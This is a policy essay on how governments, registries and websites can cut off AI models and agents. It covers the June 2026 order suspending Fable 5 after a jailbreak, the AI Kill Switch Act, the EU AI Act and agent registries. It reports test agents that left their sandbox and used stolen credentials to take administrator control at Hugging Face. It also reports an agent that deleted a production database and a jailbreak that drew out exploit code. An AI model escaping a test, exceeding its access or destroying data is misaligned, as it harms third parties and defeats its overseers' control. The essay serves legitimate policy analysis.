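On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

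At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central instruction: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic needed such a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

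The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it did not require the company to shut the models down for Americans. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality. Agents that depended on those models lost access to them whether or not they had done anything wrong, although Anthropic's older models stayed available.

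The government's case, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), comes mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he denied that the order was based on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

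Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no provider can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models for this reason would halt nearly all new releases. It said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute and through a transparent, fair process "grounded in technical facts".

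Anthropic has the better evidence on how dangerous the jailbreak was. It later tested eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and every one could produce the same exploit demonstration. But this does not fully answer the complaint that Anthropic would not fix the weakness when asked. By 30 June it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government could fairly ask why Anthropic did this only after an order. Anthropic could fairly reply that the filter also interrupts ordinary programming work more often, to stop something that other companies' models would do anyway.

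The order took the models off the market in a few hours, but it took 18 days to let them back. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he credited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them, among other things.

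It is doubtful that the order was lawful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. One of the two provisions cited in the letter deals with military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that worldwide reach unprecedented. The department had also advised companies for years that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same objection in more detail, arguing that someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never the model itself.

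Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal theory plausible on its face but notes that the House had passed a separate bill in January to bring remote access under export controls. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the department already had that power. No court had settled the question when Commerce lifted the order.

### Running the Act's clock from 12 June

Lieu responds to people who think the government already has the tools it needs by arguing that it had to improvise in June. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. One way to test his alternative is to imagine that the Secretary of Homeland Security had given Anthropic the same order that afternoon under Lieu's bill.

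| Date in 2026 | Under the AI Kill Switch Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The order takes effect | Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 14 June | Anthropic's 48 hours to petition the Secretary run out at 5:21 p.m. | Both models are off |
| 19 June | The Secretary's five days to answer a petition filed on 14 June run out; silence means refusal | Both models are off |
| 23 June | A customer has no appeal under the Act | A customer sues the government |
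| 26 June | | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 11 August | Last day to petition the appeals court | Fable 5 has been back for almost six weeks |

If Anthropic had petitioned on the first evening and the Secretary had agreed at once, the models could have been back almost immediately. Even if both had used all the time the bill allows, a successful petition would have ended the order on 19 June, 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls. But the petition goes to the same Secretary who gave the order, who would have had to admit a mistake within a week. A Secretary who preferred not to decide could let the five days pass, which in this example would have ended on a public holiday.

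The bill's main improvement is the route to a court. Anthropic would have known from the first evening which court could hear its case and which statute the judges would apply. It could also have sued before the Secretary answered, because the bill sets only a latest date for filing. But the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide, and it doesn't say whether filing pauses the order. In June, a commercial settlement of sorts came after 18 days, and an appeals court might well have taken longer.

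A petition to the Secretary would not pause an order, and that makes sense. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control at Hugging Face in less than a day, so a two-day pause could let a similar attack do most of its damage. The rule that the Secretary's silence means refusal is harder to defend. If the government has shut down a product that millions of people use, it should at least have to say that it still thinks the order was right. The bill requires the Secretary to explain the decision to Congress but sets no deadline, and it does not expressly require an explanation to the company.

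Customers would do worse than the company under the bill's appeal process, because only the company that receives the order has the right to petition. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, had been using Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Under the bill, a customer like this might still be able to sue under general administrative law, but it would first have to argue that it had the right to do so.

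### Whether the Act would have covered either incident

All of this assumes that the Secretary could have given the order, which is unlikely under the bill's own terms. A jailbreak is something a person does to a model, and Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors. Nobody had reported any deaths or large losses. That leaves only loss of control, and the government would have had to argue that a model that obeys the wrong user is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. A determined lawyer could make that argument, but Anthropic could reply that the jailbreak was structured testing, since it came from researchers examining the model's safeguards.

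The bill's power would also have applied only after an incident had occurred, whereas in June the government was worried about what attackers might do with the jailbreak later. Congress could reasonably want a power to act on such a risk, but it would have to write that power into law.

The revenue test could exclude every newly released model, because it counts what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular model, then Fable 5, which was three days old, could not meet the test because it had earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary could probably avoid this result by reading "technology" to cover all of a company's models together, or by updating the definition, but a company facing a shutdown would be sure to raise the issue.

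The July incident is harder to classify. The agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Broadband Breakfast and an opinion article against the bill in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, both note that the bill's exclusion for testing seems to describe what happened. OpenAI could argue that the test was still running throughout, and the government could respond that Hugging Face's servers weren't part of any test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

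The government's reading is more sensible, because otherwise a company could escape the law by calling its most dangerous activity a test. But a judge might not agree, and an official who has to decide in an emergency will not have a judge to ask. One more sentence in the bill could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

A second obstacle is that one of the models in the attack was unreleased. The bill applies to companies that offer a system to others and earn money from it, and OpenAI was doing neither with that model. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the Secretary might have had authority over OpenAI because of that model and still lacked clear authority over the unreleased one.

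*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that launched the bill, says the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents. The bill's text does not support this claim, and the dates help to explain why. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* and other coverage tied the bill to the Hugging Face attack, and the attack certainly helped the bill attract attention. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack, so the drafters cannot have had the incident in mind when they wrote the exclusion. They did have time to change it before 23 July, but they introduced the bill with the exclusion still in it.

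Even with a clear power, the government could not have stopped the attack, because nobody connected it to OpenAI until it was over. An order could have helped afterwards, since an inspector checking compliance might have found the model version that OpenAI's teams overlooked until 29 July.

The bill's largest gap is that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged this limit in a CNBC interview that his office republished as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), and he called these models a difficult problem because users can change them however they like. An order to the original developer would not stop a copy running on someone else's machine.

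### Standards, releases and the European Commission

Other American proposals would act earlier, or on different companies. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards and guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that many organisations cannot tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their networks, who built them or what they can reach.

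This bill addresses agents more directly than Lieu's does, and it could help the travel firm, which is not a frontier developer. But NIST writes standards and does not issue emergency orders, so whoever runs the network would still be the one to stop the agent. The two bills could work together reasonably well, since a company can't obey an order to stop an agent it can't find.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, spent September negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models. The bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge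 the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. One idea, reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), was to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Blocking a release is less disruptive than withdrawing a model, because no business depends on the model yet. If the government had found the Fable 5 jailbreak before the launch, blocking the release would have suited that dispute better than the letter of 12 June did. Blocking a release would not have helped with the July attack, in which an unreleased model did some of the damage from inside the company's own test. The senators had published no text by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks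 had stalled.

The European Union has gone further and put a power to withdraw models into law. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission can demand information from a model's provider and evaluate the model. It can then ask the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the whole Union. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such risks.

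Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores these requests up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Under the American bill, a company would have to defy an order for 75 days to incur a penalty that large.

The European process has more steps than Lieu's, and the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it asks for anything. This should make mistakes like the one in June less common, but it would also slow the Commission in an emergency, and the Act has no equivalent of the American bill's order that takes effect while the company appeals. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before its provider puts it on the market, so it would have some of the same difficulty as the American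 bill in a case like July's. The Commission deals with models and their providers, while national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on them, so the Commission could more easily withdraw a model from thousands of European agents than stop one of those agents.

### Overreach and capture

CyberScoop's article objects that any kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to use. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. Lieu's bill would require a company to be able to stop its own model, as Anthropic plainly could in June, and would let the government order it to do so. The government would not get a switch of its own, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. An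 attacker who took over a company's controls could do a lot of damage, but those controls already exist.

The article is more persuasive about dependence. If banks and power companies run agents on a few American models, an order to shut one down could itself cause an emergency. The bill requires the Secretary to consider this risk when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, but does not repeat the requirement in the section on emergency orders, where it would matter most. Foreign customers also worry that Washington could, for its own reasons, switch off a service they rely on. A Politico article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), mentions that the Secretary of State had asked US diplomats to push back against such concerns.

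Lieu answers the charge of overreach by saying that the bill leaves companies free to build what they like and only requires that someone can stop the result. He also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. That is strong support for the requirement, but much weaker evidence that voters trust this government, or the next one, to decide when to use that capability.

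The government may have singled out Anthropic. When Commerce sent its letter, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to blacklist it, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But Anthropic was not the only company to come under pressure. On 26 June another AI developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. That request was also informal, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to use if they do not cooperate. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

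Lieu would say this is why Congress should pass his bill, and on the whole he is right. A written list of incidents, a duty to consult two other officials and a named court are all better than a letter that gives no reasons. Whether they would stop a vindictive official depends mostly on how tightly the bill defines an incident, and the current definition is too loose. Lieu's article describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April because it thought it was fixing a problem. If a model from a covered company was behind it, the Secretary could call that a loss of control, since the agent was pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. Agents make mistakes like this often enough that an official who wanted to act against a particular company could soon find a reason. The main protection would then be the proportionality requirement, and the company would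 have to persuade a court that the order violated it.

A few days before the June letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government power to block dangerous models. He wanted it to depend on a third-party assessment and to include protection against political favouritism. The bill includes no such assessment. Requiring one first would slow the Secretary down, but an order could take effect at once and expire after, say, a week unless independent experts confirmed the danger. In June, that rule would have forced somebody to check whether Haiku could do the same thing.

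The opposite danger is capture, where the agency becomes too friendly with the companies to use its power. It would deal with a handful of very large firms and would need their help to understand their models. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and significant computing power for its research. This should make the government's judgements better informed, but officials would also be relying on equipment and expertise from a company they might have to shut down.

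If Congress also overrode state laws, as the Senate draft would, there might be no other public body to act if the federal one didn't. In its coalition letter, ARI asks Congress to leave states free to set stricter rules, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. His own bill gives CISA powers that do not depend on a company's goodwill, including subpoenas and inspections. But the bill exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so journalists and researchers would struggle to find out whether the agency was being too lenient with a company. Congress might not know either, because the bill requires the Secretary to report to it after giving an order but not after deciding against one.

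## The case for registries that share the power under common rules

A federation of registries would divide the power that the AI Kill Switch Act would give to one Secretary. Each registry could cut off only the agents it vouched for, so a mistake would affect only those agents, whereas the order of 12 June took two models away from every customer. The federation would expel a registry that abused its power or never used it.

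Registries would also give victims somewhere to complain, which Hugging Face lacked in July. A registry records who is responsible for each agent, so a shop would know where to send a complaint about a registered agent, and the registry would have to reply. One successful complaint could protect every shop that checks the registry, including small ones with nobody to investigate fraud.

Web certificates are the best evidence that registries could share this power under common rules. Authorities in many countries issue certificates under such rules without a treaty, and browsers check them billions of times a day.

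### How the web expels a certificate authority

A certificate authority can revoke only the certificates it issued. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers vote on common rules, sets the grounds and deadlines for revocation. An authority has 24 hours to revoke a certificate if someone has stolen its key, and five days for most other faults. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep their own list of trusted authorities.

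Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner who writes the blog Unmitigated Risk, distinguishes the chain of signatures behind a website's certificate from the hierarchy of accountability behind the authority that issued it. The signatures show who vouched for the website, while the hierarchy explains why browsers trust the authority and when they stop. Hurst thinks the hierarchy has always mattered more, and the history of expulsions supports this, since browsers have stopped accepting authorities whose signatures were still mathematically valid.

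DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served businesses and parts of the government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder got into its systems and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one that worked for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked those it could find, but it missed the Google certificate and did not warn the public. In August, someone used that certificate to spy on people in Iran. Investigators later counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had been exposed to it.

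On 29 August, after an Iranian user asked about a strange Chrome warning on a Google help forum, browser makers began to stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates. Revoking the fraudulent Google certificate would have dealt with the fraud they knew about, but they went further because DigiNotar had kept quiet about the break-in for almost six weeks and could not say for certain which other certificates the intruder had made.

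Browser makers at first continued to trust the certificates that DigiNotar managed for public services, at the Dutch government's request. The government withdrew that request within days, once investigators found that the intruder might have reached those systems too. Microsoft still delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week so that public bodies could replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

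The DigiNotar case also revealed a weakness that agent registries could easily inherit. Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, but any certificate authority could issue a certificate for any domain name. Google's users therefore depended on the worst-run authority their browser trusted.

Entrust, a much larger American authority, lost browsers' trust without a break-in. On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Earlier that year Entrust had found more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link to its policies. The omission put nobody in danger, but Entrust did not revoke the certificates within five days because replacing them would have disrupted its customers. Mozilla and Apple later set their own dates to stop trusting new Entrust certificates.

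Chrome's cutoff date let websites keep using the Entrust certificates they already had. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs, which stamp each with the time, and Chrome still accepted any Entrust certificate stamped no later than 11 November 2024. A shop that had renewed in October could use its certificate until it expired, up to 13 months later, and buy the next one elsewhere. Google relied on the log's stamp because an authority can put a false date on a certificate, as the Chinese authority WoSign had done some years earlier to get around a different deadline.

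Rejecting only the certificates issued after a set date suits a careless certificate authority, because its existing certificates are mostly sound. It would have been useless against DigiNotar, whose existing certificates were the danger. A federation of registries would need both gradual and immediate expulsion, and someone who could quickly tell which one a case called for.

### The Agent Name Service

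Existing directories of AI agents have little in common. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs, including a central list of tools that AI models can use, a Microsoft directory that companies use to manage their own agents, and "agent cards" that owners publish on their own websites. Programs that use the central list keep copies of it, so a deleted entry can remain in a copy until the program next fetches the list.

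The Agent Name Service (ANS) comes closer to the certificate system. It began in 2025 as a research paper and a project of OWASP, a software security non-profit. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each agent a name and a certificate. A registration authority checks the applicant and the legal entity behind it, then obtains the certificate from a certificate authority. It can later have the certificate revoked or remove the agent from the registry. The paper gives a stolen key as an example of a reason to revoke. Other agents learn of a revocation when they verify the certificate, by checking a revocation list or asking the issuer.

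The second version ties each agent to a domain name. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), the registration authority confirms that the applicant controls the domain, issues a certificate for one version of the agent, and records the event in a public log that nobody can alter. If control of the domain changes, the authority must revoke the old registration. Any change to the agent's software requires a new registration. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a registry that immediately revokes the previous version's certificate when this happens.

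These grounds concern identity, and the authority does not judge conduct. Courtney and colleagues compare it to a notary and leave behaviour to separate companies, which would score agents on things like payments and disputes. A monitoring service compares an agent's live records with the log, but it can only publish its findings and cannot revoke. The authority therefore has no clear grounds to act against an agent that cheats people from a domain it really controls.

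In their own motivating example, a company's payment agent is told to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, which might be an impostor with a look-alike domain. Registration alone would not expose an impostor, because it controls its domain just as the real supplier does. The payment agent would have to demand something that ANS makes optional, such as an identifier that links the registration to a named organisation.

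ANS allows many registration authorities, each with its own log. A planned Federation Registry would distribute the root certificates of authorities that follow the rules. Removing an authority's certificate from that set would presumably have the same effect as Google's decision on Entrust. But the design starts with a single authority and adds the federation later, so until then nobody could expel an authority that broke the rules.

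The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many large open-source projects, announced on 23 June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. Its supporters include GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Cisco and Salesforce, and GoDaddy says it has already created a registry. None of this shows that separate registries have begun to enforce rules on one another.

### NANDA's trust zones

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement, which it describes as a quilt. For each agent, the NANDA index would hold a very short record or a pointer to another registry that has the details. A company could keep control of its own agents, a government could have a national section, and individuals could register directly with NANDA.

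Under NANDA, organisations that issue credentials would belong to "trust zones", which might each cover a company, an industry or a region. Each zone would set its own rules for issuing and revoking credentials, and zones could agree to recognise one another's. An industry registry could therefore revoke credentials for misconduct if its zone's rules allowed it, while a registry in another zone might revoke them only for stolen keys. This makes NANDA easier to join than a system with one set of rules, but it loses much of the benefit of common rules.

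NANDA also lets whoever receives a credential set their own conditions for accepting it. A bank could accept credentials only from issuers on its own list, or require two independent audits of an agent. If a zone became careless, other zones could end their agreements with it and the bank could stop accepting its credentials, though another bank could keep accepting them. NANDA therefore falls somewhere between federated and decentralised authority.

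Others would learn of a revocation by checking a status list. Raskar and colleagues aim for this to take less than a second, but that is a design target, not a measurement from a working global network. Removing an agent from the index would have less immediate effect, because agents that are already connected to each other can continue without it. Raskar and colleagues built prototypes of part of the system, and Singh and colleagues mention work with NANDA inside companies.

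### OpenAgenet's root, registrars and discovery nodes

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes a network with a clearer chain of command. Registrar nodes accept and check agents. A root platform then verifies each entry again and publishes it, and discovery nodes copy the published entries so that people and programs can search them.

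The network can suspend, restore or revoke a registrar or a discovery node after a proposal and a vote, and it records the outcome on a blockchain. Xu describes the grounds in general terms, saying that an outside node may lose its authorisation in "an abnormal situation". An agent's controller or the network's governors can suspend the agent's own entry, but Xu wants evidence such as a signature or a recorded decision, not just a network timeout.

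Other nodes receive a decision through software that reads the blockchain and keeps a list of who is currently authorised. If a discovery node's copy of the list is out of date, the node may still show old results if it labels them, but it must not use them to approve anything risky.

After a registrar is revoked, the root platform refuses new entries from it and reviews the agents it already registered instead of revoking them automatically. Honest agents can therefore keep operating, much as websites with existing Entrust certificates kept working after Chrome stopped trusting new ones.

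OpenAgenet has used these powers, though apparently only for practice. According to its public log, the network revoked five nodes on 4 June 2026, less than an hour after authorising them. About two hours later it suspended five others, one after another, for about 30 seconds each. The names include "Test Registrar" and "Legacy Registrar 1", so this looks like a rehearsal and a clean-up, and it is no evidence of how the network would treat a registrar that resisted.

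The log also records a milder measure. On 29 June the network restricted one registrar to software engineering agents, then expanded this to 28 categories about an hour later. A registry for wholesalers doesn't need to vouch for a bank's agent. If browsers had limited DigiNotar in a similar way, it could not have vouched for Google.

OpenAgenet is less federated than it looks, because it has only one root platform. Xu lists coordination among several roots as future work. The registrars share the work of checking agents, but whoever controls the root's governance has final authority over all of them.

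### A fraud that the agent's own registry ignores

Suppose a trade association for wholesale buyers runs a registry. One of its agents orders 40 pairs of running shoes from an online shop at $110 a pair. The shoes arrive, but the agent sends the shop forged courier records showing they never did, and collects $4,400 in refunds. The shop belongs to a different registry, run by retailers. The buyers' registry earns a fee from the agent's operator and does not want to lose it.

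The timetable below borrows its first deadline from the certificate rules and makes up the rest.

| Day | Who acts | What happens | Where the agent can still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop | It blocks the agent and sends the signed orders and forged records to the retailers' registry | Every other shop |
| 1 | The retailers' registry | It tells its members to refuse the agent and asks the buyers' registry to suspend it within 24 hours | Shops outside the retailers' registry |
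| 2 | The buyers' registry | It lets the deadline pass | The same |
| 3 | The federation | It suspends the agent across all member registries and demands an explanation from the buyers' registry | Services that do not check |
| 30 | The federation | It finds that the buyers' registry ignored several similar complaints, and sets a date after which members will not accept its new registrations | The same |

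The retailers' registry cannot revoke the agent's credential because it did not issue it. It can only stop its own members from accepting the credential, but this still turns one shop's discovery into protection for all of them on the first day. The signatures on the orders prove which agent placed them, so the registry does not have to rely on the shop's account for that, although it still has to check that the courier records are false.

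By the time the federation expels the buyers' registry, expulsion does very little to stop this agent. A gradual expulsion, which spares credentials issued before a set date, would protect the fraudster along with everyone else on the list. The federation therefore needs the power on day 3 to override a registry's decision on a single agent. Browser makers can do this with certificates by sending their browsers a list of individual ones to reject.

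Letting the federation act against an agent departs from the principle that each registry decides only about its own agents. The federation would find it hard to do without this power, though, because a registry that protects a fraudster could otherwise refuse to act for weeks while the federation considered its case. A reasonable limit would be to let the federation suspend an agent but not revoke it, and only after the agent's own registry had missed a deadline.

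None of the three projects offers the whole procedure. In ANS, the buyers' registry may have broken no rule, because its job was to check who controlled a domain. The retailers would have to hope that a scoring company lowered the agent's score. With NANDA, the retailers could reject every credential from the buyers' registry, but that would shut out its honest agents too. OpenAgenet's governors could suspend the registrar, but would then have to decide separately what to do about the agent.

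Registries would still need a common list of misconduct that justifies a cut-off. Certificate authorities mostly revoke certificates for problems that someone can verify quickly, like a stolen key, and have been reluctant to go further. Let's Encrypt, which issues more certificates than any other authority, argued in 2015 that authorities were badly placed to police what websites contain. Registries could begin with the conduct that leaves the best evidence, such as forging documents or using stolen passwords, and leave disputes about the quality of goods to the courts.

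### Whether a few companies would really be in charge

Browser makers hold most of the power in the certificate system, and calling it a federation can obscure this. Authorities vote on the common rules, but a browser maker can impose stricter ones alone. Hurst describes a recent case in which Chrome required authorities to stop issuing website certificates that a program could also use to identify itself when contacting another service. Chrome set 15 June 2026 as the date to start distrusting new certificates of this kind. Sectigo and DigiCert, two of the largest authorities, changed their default certificates months in advance.

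Hurst thinks Chrome was right, because mixing the two uses had made the whole system harder to update. But the change removed one way for an agent to prove its identity to a shop, and the agents' operators had no vote. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it was judging a competitor when it dropped Entrust in 2024.

There are good answers to the worry about Entrust. Its failures were on public record, and Mozilla, which sells no certificates, reached the same conclusion as Google. Entrust's customers had to find another supplier, but they kept their websites. A company that disagreed with Google could set its own computers to keep trusting Entrust. Power over a list of authorities is easier to accept when several organisations keep separate lists and an expelled authority's customers can switch to another.

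It is much less clear who would keep the lists for agents. People reach websites through a browser, and most never change the list it came with. When an agent contacts a shop, though, the shop's own software checks the agent. The power would probably go to whoever supplies that software, which might be a payment network, a cloud company or the organisation that runs the ANS Federation Registry. Some of those companies also sell agents, so they would have the same conflict of interest as Google.

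The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which discussed agent directories with 25 executives and officials at a security conference in 2026, warns that whoever controls the directories controls which agents anyone can find, and that the market is moving towards proprietary ones. It wants governments to require platforms to support at least one open standard. That would make it easier for an operator to leave a bad registry, but it would not settle who may expel that registry. At least two organisations that do not sell agents should keep lists of trusted registries, and shops should be able to switch between the lists.

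### Registries that compete by being lax

A registry that charges operators a fee has a reason to be lenient with them. If it suspends agents promptly, some operators will move to a less strict registry, and the worst will leave first. Entrust's reluctance to revoke certificates shows that such leniency occurs even in a mature system. Customers can also resist. In 2024, one obtained a court order to delay a revocation by DigiCert.

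Audits help less than one might hope. DigiNotar had passed its audits. Hurst complains that accountants often do the audits instead of security specialists, and that they check a sample of evidence supplied by the company that is paying them. TRUSTe's privacy seals, which Chan and colleagues cite as a warning, failed for similar reasons.

Supporters of federation can reply that a lax registry may gain customers for a while, but it loses all its new business if the federation expels it and stops accepting its registrations. Size offers only limited protection. Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities in the world when Google decided to phase out trust in its certificates, a process Chrome completed in 2018. Phasing out trust gradually makes such decisions possible, because no browser maker would want to break a large share of the web at once.

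But the threat of expulsion works slowly. Google's complaints about Entrust went back six years, while a fraudulent agent can do its damage in a weekend. This is the main reason to let the federation suspend a single agent after a missed deadline. It could also publish how long each registry takes to answer complaints, so that shops could be wary of a slow registry long before the federation expelled it.

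The public logs in ANS could supply some of these figures if each entry included a reason. Without reasons, the logs might mislead. A registry that revokes an old certificate at every software update, as GoDaddy's does, would appear strict even if it had never acted on a complaint.

### Agents that never register

A registry has nothing to revoke if the agent is not on its list, as with OpenAI's escaped test agents or an agent that works through a person's web browser. If registration brings a risk of suspension and no benefit, operators who expect trouble will not register.

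For years, many websites did without a certificate, and browsers displayed them normally. Let's Encrypt then began offering free certificates, and in July 2018 Chrome started to label every site without one "Not secure". Services could put similar pressure on agents to register. A shop might let an unregistered agent look at prices but require registration before it could place an order or claim a refund.

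For this to be fair, registration has to be easy. Registering an agent with ANS takes only a domain, a version number, an address where the agent can be reached and a request for a certificate. Registering again after every software change would be tedious, but Courtney and colleagues provide a tool that does it with one command. Privacy may be a harder problem for individuals, who might not want a public log of every agent they run.

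The comparison with websites is imperfect because a shop often cannot tell whether a visitor is an agent, whereas a browser always knows whether a site has presented a certificate. ANS also focuses on cases where a program checks an agent before connecting to it. That suits the supplier's invoicing agent better than the shopping agent, which makes the first contact with the shop.

Pressure to register will therefore work best on agents that benefit from being recognised, such as those that spend money for their users. It won't do much to stop intruders. OpenAI's agents got through Hugging Face's systems partly by using credentials they had stolen there, and a service that already accepts a credential as its own has no reason to check which registry the visitor belongs to.

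## The case for letting each website and each user decide

A website or bank can lock an account that starts to behave strangely without knowing who is behind it. In July, Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents because of what it saw them doing on its systems, before it knew whose they were.

The receiving service also knows how much an agent is disrupting it. Ten thousand requests an hour might seriously disrupt a small ticket seller but hardly affect a large library that wants people to use its catalogue. A single limit for both would be wrong for at least one of them. A ticket seller that sets its own limit has good reason to get it right, because it loses sales if the limit is too strict and agents can take its tickets if the limit is too lenient.

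The user has a separate power, because the agent acts on authority she gave it. She can take that authority back without proving that the agent did anything wrong, for example because she dislikes the shoes it picks.

Mistakes also do less harm when each website decides for itself. If one shop blocks a user's agent by mistake, she can buy from another. A government that wanted to silence an agent for republishing banned news would have to persuade thousands of services instead of one registry. Unfortunately, spreading out the decision protects a fraudster's agent just as well.

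### Refusing an agent that signs its requests

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the bots they do not want. Amazon used its file to refuse two OpenAI bots, one that looks up live information for ChatGPT users and one that supports OpenAI's search engine. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file is not legally binding and that bots can ignore it. A bot can also give a false name, including that of an ordinary browser.

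Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for signed web requests, would make the name much harder to fake. To use it, the operator of the shoe-buying agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a directory on its own domain. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the shop's domain name, the time of signing and an expiry time, so a thief who copies it cannot use it at another shop or after it expires. The shop fetches the public key, checks the signature and applies its own rule, such as letting the agent browse but not buy, or refusing every key in that operator's directory.

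If one shop blocks an agent, other shops can still admit it. A valid signature identifies the operator, but it does not show that a user asked for the purchase. The shop may also be unable to distinguish one misbehaving instance from the others, because an operator can use the same key for thousands of instances.

Signing has the same weakness as registration. A website can easily block an agent that signs, but one that poses as a person using Chrome gets in until somebody works out what it is. The shop cannot refuse all unsigned requests, because its human customers send those too, but it could reward signing with higher spending limits or fewer puzzles to solve.

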